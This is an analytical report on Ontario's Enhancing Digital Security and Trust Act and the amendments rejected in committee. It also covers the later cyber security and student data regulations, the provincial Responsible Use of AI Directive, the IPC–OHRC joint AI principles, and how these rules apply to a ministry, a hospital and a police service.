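Another amendment, which did concern AI, lost 6–1. It would have required public bodies to publish information about their use of an AI system and the results of any compliance assessment. Riddell warned that the details could help hackers. Glover answered that the amendment would only let people know when they were dealing with AI. But section 5 already required the public bodies it covered to tell the public about their use of AI, so the new part was the assessment results. The OHRC had asked for something similar.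 Riddell's concern did apply to those results, but the amendment would have let the cabinet decide by regulation what to withhold.

Kosseim also wanted to protect people who reported breaches of EDSTA. Under her proposal, employees could have gone to her office or to an official chosen by the minister, and anyone who punished them for it would have faced a fine of up to $5,000. Riddell said the Public Service of Ontario Act already protected whistleblowers. That Act deals with provincial public servants, but EDSTA also covers municipalities and school boards, so the proposal would have helped most in cases such as a city employee who knew that a housing model was unfair.

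### What privacy law gained

Schedule 2 brought FIPPA much closer to other modern privacy laws. Provincial institutions must prepare a privacy impact assessment before collecting personal information, give the IPC a copy if it asks, and report any breach that creates a real risk of significant harm. The IPC can review an institution's practices, demand records and order changes. Whistleblowers can ask the IPC to keep their identities confidential. The government's original bill included all of these measures, and Kosseim's submission welcomed them as "long overdue". Neither of the two successful amendments changed Schedule 2.

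Kosseim's most urgent request on FIPPA concerned the right to complain, which the bill gave only to people whom an institution had notified of a breach. Someone who found out independently that an employee had been snooping in their file would have no such right, nor would someone who thought a ministry was collecting too much personal information. Kosseim called the clause one of the narrowest she had seen. The IPC could still open a review if it had other reasons to suspect a violation, so a tip might prompt one, but the person who sent it would have no right to a response.

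She also asked for data minimisation, a rule that institutions may collect, use and disclose only the personal information they need. Ontario's health and child welfare laws already had such a rule. It would matter a great deal for AI because developers often want as much data as they can get. Glover described one amendment as a limit on collection, but its text restricted only the outside organizations that receive data from an institution. The committee never voted on a general minimisation rule for FIPPA.

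Kosseim found two gaps in the rules on impact assessments. An institution could start collecting information before it had reduced the risks if reducing them first was "not possible", and she wanted to limit that exception to low-risk cases. An institution also did not have to update an assessment unless the purpose of using or disclosing the information changed significantly. A ministry could later let an AI vendor's staff see benefit files for the same purpose as before without reconsidering the risks. She wanted to require an update after any significant change, including a change in who had access.

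Kosseim wanted FIPPA to treat children's data as sensitive. Riddell answered that FIPPA does not cover school boards or children's aid societies, which was correct, though it does cover hospitals. He gave no reasons for opposing the last ten amendments that the committee voted down, including those on wider complaints and both changes to impact assessments.

Kosseim also wanted the same changes made to municipal privacy law. Municipal institutions, which include school boards and public libraries, had accounted for two-thirds of the privacy breaches and complaints reported to her office in each of the previous two years.

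### The Act at Royal Assent

On 25 November, four days after the committee finished, the House adopted its report, debated the bill at third reading and passed it, and the bill received Royal Assent, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's record. EDSTA became law with no purpose clause, no mention of human rights, no list of banned uses and no role for the IPC. The table sorts the two bodies' main requests into those already in the bill, those left to regulation and those not adopted. None was added by amendment. "Left to regulation" means that the cabinet may grant the request but does not have to.

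| Request | Made or supported by | Outcome | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights in the preamble | OHRC | Not adopted | Chair ruled the amendment out of order |
| Principles in the Act itself | Both | Not adopted | Governance framework amendment lost 6–1 |
| Human rights assessment before use | OHRC | Left to regulation | Section 5 leaves risk management to the cabinet |
| Explanations and human review | Both | Left to regulation | Section 6 requires human oversight but no power to reverse a decision |
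| Disclosure of AI use | Both | Already in the bill | Applies only to prescribed bodies |
| Publication of assessment results | OHRC | Left to regulation | Amendment lost 6–1 |
| Stricter rules for riskier systems | IPC | Left to regulation | No vote on risk levels |
| List of banned uses | Both | Left to regulation | Amendment lost 6–1 |
| Clear power to halt unlawful systems | OHRC | Not adopted | No amendment moved |
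| Early rules for police and social assistance | OHRC | Left to regulation | Cabinet chooses the order |
| IPC oversight under EDSTA | IPC | Not adopted | Amendment lost, votes not recorded |
| Consultation before regulations | IPC | Not adopted | Lost with the governance framework |
| Published directives | IPC | Not adopted | Two amendments lost 6–1 |
| Whistleblower protection in EDSTA | IPC | Not adopted | Amendment lost 6–1 |
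| Privacy impact assessments, breach reports and IPC reviews in FIPPA | IPC | Already in the bill | Provincial institutions only |
| Wider grounds for privacy complaints | IPC | Not adopted | Amendment lost 6–1 |
| Data minimisation in FIPPA | IPC | Not adopted | No vote on a general rule |
| Tighter rules on privacy impact assessments | IPC | Not adopted | Two amendments lost 6–1 |
| Matching changes to municipal privacy law | IPC | Not adopted | No amendment moved |

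## What has bound public bodies since 2025

The AI sections of EDSTA came into force on 29 January 2025, but nearly two years later there is no sign that they bind any public body. The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought sections 1 to 16 into force on that date and most of the FIPPA amendments, including those on privacy impact assessments and breach reports, on 1 July 2025. The cabinet then had every power it needed to regulate AI, but it has used EDSTA for cyber security and school software, and has governed its own ministries' use of AI through an internal directive.

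### The first two regulations

The cabinet made two regulations under EDSTA on 12 March 2026, and both took effect on 1 July.

The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 51/26* (2026) sets cyber security requirements for colleges, universities, most public hospitals, children's aid societies and school boards. It does not cover ministries, municipalities or police. Each body must name a senior manager as its contact with the ministry, and an alternate. Within a year, it must assess how mature its cyber security is. It must repeat the assessment every two years and send the ministry a summary with an overall score. It must also report a critical incident within 72 hours of confirming it.

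The regulation does not mention AI. A hospital would have to report an attack that shut down its AI triage software and put patients at risk. It probably would not have to report that the same software scored Black patients as healthier than they were, because the software would be working as designed.

Under the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 52/26* (2026), a school board that is going to share a pupil's personal information with a software company must give written notice to the parents, or to the pupil if they are 16 or 17. The notice must list the information, the purpose, the legal authority, the software and the company, and explain what someone can do if they think the board or company has misused the data. An earlier breach at PowerSchool, an educational technology company, affected almost four million students, parents and teachers across 20 Ontario school boards, according to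 Law Times' *IPC says it expects steady government progress in implementing recommendations*.

This second regulation covers some AI tools incidentally. A parent would learn that a tutoring app receives their child's marks, but the notice need not mention that the app uses AI. Finding out what software a whole board uses may be harder. Bill 97, the 2026 budget law, excluded certain records prepared or collected under EDSTA from the access to information laws. According to WeirFoulds, these include the names of software that school boards acquire, so a board could probably refuse to give a journalist a list of its software.

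The government did publish drafts of the regulations for comment first, as McCarthy had promised the committee.

### Two years without an AI regulation

Two days after the government filed the two regulations, the law firm Hicks Morley pointed out in *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) that neither dealt with AI. In July, the Government of Ontario's web page on the law, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, still listed only those two. In September, the OECD's database of AI policies described the Act's benefits as expected "if regulations are approved". There is no sign that the cabinet had made an AI regulation, or published a draft of one, by early December 2026.

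The government has not committed to making one either. Its page *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario* says it will keep consulting "as we consider potential requirements for the broader public sector". On 30 November 2026 the government released an AI strategy and new rules for data centres (Casaletto, 2026, *Ontario unveils AI strategy, new rules for data centres*). The strategy is mainly about the economy and aims for 65 per cent of businesses to adopt AI by 2031. *Ontario AI Industrial Strategy* (2026), an assessment by the Canadian Shield Institute, an independent policy group, says the strategy offers public-trust frameworks, some of them still to come, instead of AI-specific legislation.

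The OECD entry defends this approach as flexible, much as the government did in 2024, but after two years hospitals and cities still have no AI rules.

### The Responsible Use of AI Directive

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* took effect on 1 December 2024, six days after Bill 194 received Royal Assent. The Management Board of Cabinet issued it, and it does not depend on EDSTA. It covers all ministries and provincial agencies that use AI in a policy, program or service, including tools that anyone can use online. It does not cover hospitals, universities, school boards, municipalities or municipal police. The government suggests only that other organizations can use its principles to write their own policies.

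Before a ministry uses an AI system, it must write down the problem it wants to solve and decide whether AI is justified. It must then identify the risks, give the use a risk level, and apply controls in proportion to that level. Afterwards it must keep monitoring the system and update the assessment. This is close to the graduated approach that Kosseim wanted in the Act, except that the Directive does not define the levels or specify the controls for each, leaving those details to further policies and guidance. Agencies must follow the same steps and set up their own approval process.

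The disclosure rules are more concrete. Ministries must report their AI uses and the risks to the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement every year, and work with that ministry to publish a list of uses. If people deal directly with AI, such as a chatbot, or if AI plays a part in a decision about them, such as whether they qualify for a benefit, the ministry must disclose this publicly and give people a way to ask about it. Someone who received only a letter of refusal might then learn that AI was involved. Under the Directive, however, these rules create no new way to have a decision reviewed.

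The Directive also mentions human rights, which EDSTA does not. One of its principles requires ministries to use AI in ways that respect the Charter and the Code, and to consider possible discrimination when they decide "if and how" to use it. Ten days before the Directive took effect, government members voted down an amendment that would have written human rights into EDSTA. They evidently did not object to the idea itself. But the Directive does not require a separate human rights impact assessment, so a ministry could treat discrimination as one item in a general list of risks.

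Only the government enforces the Directive. Deputy ministers, the senior civil servants who run ministries, and the heads of agencies must ensure that their organizations comply. The Management Board receives an annual report and can grant exemptions in exceptional circumstances. The chief information security officer can block an activity that poses an imminent and serious security risk, but the Directive gives nobody a similar power over a system that discriminates. It sets no penalties, bans no particular use of AI, and gives neither the OHRC nor the IPC a role.

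For ministries, the Directive covers much of what the two bodies wanted on risk, disclosure and human rights. It does little to meet their request for rules that a government could not quietly change, because the Management Board can rewrite it without a vote in the Assembly. The officials responsible for the policy must review the Directive at least every two years.

### The watchdogs after passage

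Kosseim criticized the new law almost immediately. She wrote in a blog post that Bill 194 was arguably the most consequential bill of the session and had "missed the opportunity" to secure people's trust in AI (Singh, 2024, *Privacy Commissioner*).

In June 2025 the Commissioner pressed for regulations in her annual report, the IPC's *From Vision to Impact* (2025). The accompanying news release, the IPC's *Information and Privacy Commissioner urges government to close regulatory gaps* (2025), called for binding guardrails on public sector AI, independent oversight, and changes to municipal privacy law to match those in FIPPA. Bill 97 made the municipal changes in April 2026, and Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner highlights FIPPA, MFIPPA reforms in 2025 annual report* describes them as similar to the provincial reforms. The government has not acted on the calls for binding guardrails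 and independent oversight.

On 21 January 2026 the two watchdogs published their own guidance. Kosseim told Global News (*Ontario watchdogs release strategy for ‘responsible’ use of artificial intelligence*) that they felt it was urgent to remind institutions of their existing obligations, and that her office had already received a number of complaints about AI. She hoped for binding regulations "sooner rather than later". The law professor Teresa Scassa wrote that the document filled a gap left by the province's delay.

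The IPC and OHRC's *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* keeps the six principles of 2024 and asks organizations to apply them throughout a system's life. Most of the practical demands belong naturally to one of five stages:

- Design: establish clear legal authority for using personal information, use no more of it than necessary, correct bias in the training data, and assess the effects on privacy and human rights.
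- Testing: show with objective evidence that the system meets independent standards and works for Ontario's different communities.
- Deployment: tell people when they are dealing with AI, and make a named person responsible for the system.
- Operation: keep checking the results, let a human intervene, and answer people who question or challenge a decision.
- Decommissioning: turn off a system that has become unsafe, review the harm, and keep the records needed to explain its past decisions.

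The biggest change from 2024 concerns oversight, where the OHRC has in effect joined the IPC's main request. Both now say that an independent body should be able to enforce the principles and order corrections, and that whistleblowers should be able to go to it without fear of reprisal.

The joint version of the privacy principle also replaces the consent that the OHRC wanted in 2024 with lawful authority. It adds that people should be able to choose a human decision-maker when a high-risk automated process could materially affect their well-being, and to have other automated decisions reviewed. The joint version is more workable and begins to separate serious uses from trivial ones.

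The demand for explanations remains difficult to meet. The OHRC no longer expects an institution to understand its system in all situations, and the level of detail may vary with the audience. But an institution must still be able to describe how and why a system produced its output, and the document expressly includes large language models, whose developers cannot fully do this. The document also has no list of banned uses. Its closest equivalent is a statement that AI must not unduly target people in public or social movements or subject marginalized communities to excessive surveillance.

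The two commissioners sent the principles to Michelle DiEmanuele, the head of Ontario's public service, with a comparison to the Directive. That comparison, *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive*, tactfully presents the principles as practical detail for a policy the government already has, and says the aim is to help without adding to anyone's burden. This is optimistic, because the principles ask institutions to verify a system's performance independently instead of trusting the vendor, and to carry out privacy, human rights and algorithmic impact assessments, all of which takes time and money. The comparison also warns that without such detail an institution might assume that treating everyone identically is enough, when identical treatment can discriminate.

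The principles are not law, but *IPC and OHRC lay down new principles for responsible use of AI* (Di Sauro and Kulinich, 2026) explains that they will inform how the two regulators assess organizations. They have some force where they overlap with privacy law. *Ontario’s AI Law is an ‘empty shell’, privacy watchdog warns* (Urosevic, 2026) reports that the IPC had already taken a similar position on vendor contracts and impact assessments in a decision about McMaster University's use of biometric software to monitor exams.

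The phrase in that headline comes from Christopher Parsons, the IPC official who had advised the committee on levels of risk. At a conference in April 2026, he called EDSTA a "highly laudable effort" but "no more than an empty shell", because its key protections would have to come from regulations. By then the cabinet had filed the two regulations on cyber security and students' data, so his description was too sweeping for the Act as a whole, though accurate for AI.

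### A ministry, a hospital and a police service

Suppose three public bodies each adopt a system that scores people for risk. A ministry scores benefit applicants for possible fraud, a hospital scores patients on how likely they are to become seriously ill, and a municipal police service scores residents on how likely they are to commit violence. The following rules apply in December 2026.

| Rule | Ministry | Hospital | Municipal police service |
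|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main privacy law | FIPPA | Health privacy law for patient records, FIPPA for most others | Municipal privacy act |
| Privacy impact assessment required by statute | Yes, before collecting personal information | Under FIPPA, but probably not for patient records | From 1 January 2027 |
| Responsible Use of AI Directive | Yes | No | No |
| EDSTA's AI duties | None yet | None yet | None yet |
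| EDSTA's cyber security regulation | No | Yes | No |
| Where to take a discrimination claim | Human Rights Tribunal | Human Rights Tribunal | Human Rights Tribunal |
| Where to take a privacy concern | IPC | IPC | IPC |

The benefit applicant is the most likely to find out about the score, because the Directive requires the ministry to disclose that AI helps decide who qualifies. If the system marked people down for a disability, the applicant could go to the Tribunal within a year and could also use any appeal that the benefit program offers. If the problem was misuse of personal information, the applicant could alert the IPC, although FIPPA's narrow right to complain might not cover the case. If the ministry had skipped the Directive's risk assessment, the applicant could raise it only with the government itself. FIPPA requires its own assessment before a ministry collects personal information,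 but a ministry that ran new software on old files might argue that this duty did not apply.

Hospitals are subject to FIPPA, and *Recent Amendments to FIPPA* (Saban, Hart and Chernos, 2025) includes them among the institutions that must now report privacy breaches. Patient records, however, fall mainly under the Personal Health Information Protection Act, which treats hospitals as "health information custodians" (Mondaq, *What Health Organizations Need to Know About the New AI Scribe Guidelines*). Anyone with reasonable grounds to suspect a violation of that Act can complain to the IPC, which can issue binding orders. The patient therefore has a firmer right to complain about privacy than the benefit applicant does.

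If the scores were discriminatory, however, the patient would have to go to the Tribunal, and no AI rule requires the hospital to test for discrimination or disclose that it uses scores. Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators, including the IPC, addressed this gap on 29 October 2026 in a resolution, *Canada’s federal, provincial, and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds* (2026). They urged governments to pass or amend laws so that AI systems meet the same six principles, and to legally require everyone who develops, buys or uses AI in health care to have a governance framework. The resolution does not bind hospitals, but it shows that privacy regulators across Canada now join Ontario's two watchdogs in wanting these principles written into law.

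Police have the fewest specific rules, although a mistaken score could deprive someone of their liberty. The service must obey the Code, the Charter and the municipal privacy act. From 1 January 2027, it must also assess privacy risks before collecting personal information. Open Council's *Privacy Impact Assessments (PIA) required for provincial institutions* confirms that this duty covers police services boards, the civilian bodies that govern municipal forces. Before that date, the IPC can look into a complaint but has only limited power to order the service to change its practices.

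The Law Commission of Ontario (2024) told the committee that Bill 194 excluded AI used in criminal justice. But EDSTA's text covers every institution under the municipal privacy act, including the police, so the cabinet could regulate the scoring system whenever it chose. In October 2026, after studying AI in criminal justice, the Law Commission asked for more than regulation under EDSTA. Its 29 recommendations included a dedicated provincial statute, a public registry of AI systems and a specialized supervisory body. In the meantime, it wanted existing institutions such as the Inspector General of Policing and the Law Enforcement Complaints Agency to take on extra duties.

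Some police boards have begun to write their own rules. The Hamilton Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* relies on the board's powers under the provincial policing statute and cites both the joint principles and the Directive. The government and the watchdogs hoped their guidance would spread this way, but each board can choose how much of it to adopt, and its policy applies only within its own jurisdiction.

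A resident who thought the police score was discriminatory could apply to the Tribunal. They could take a privacy concern to the IPC, a complaint about an officer's conduct to the Law Enforcement Complaints Agency, and a complaint about the service's policies or the adequacy of its policing to the Inspector General. But they would first have to learn that the score existed, and no provincial AI rule yet requires a municipal police service to tell residents that it is scoring them. Private employers in Ontario, by contrast, must now tell job seekers if they use AI in hiring, Global News reported.
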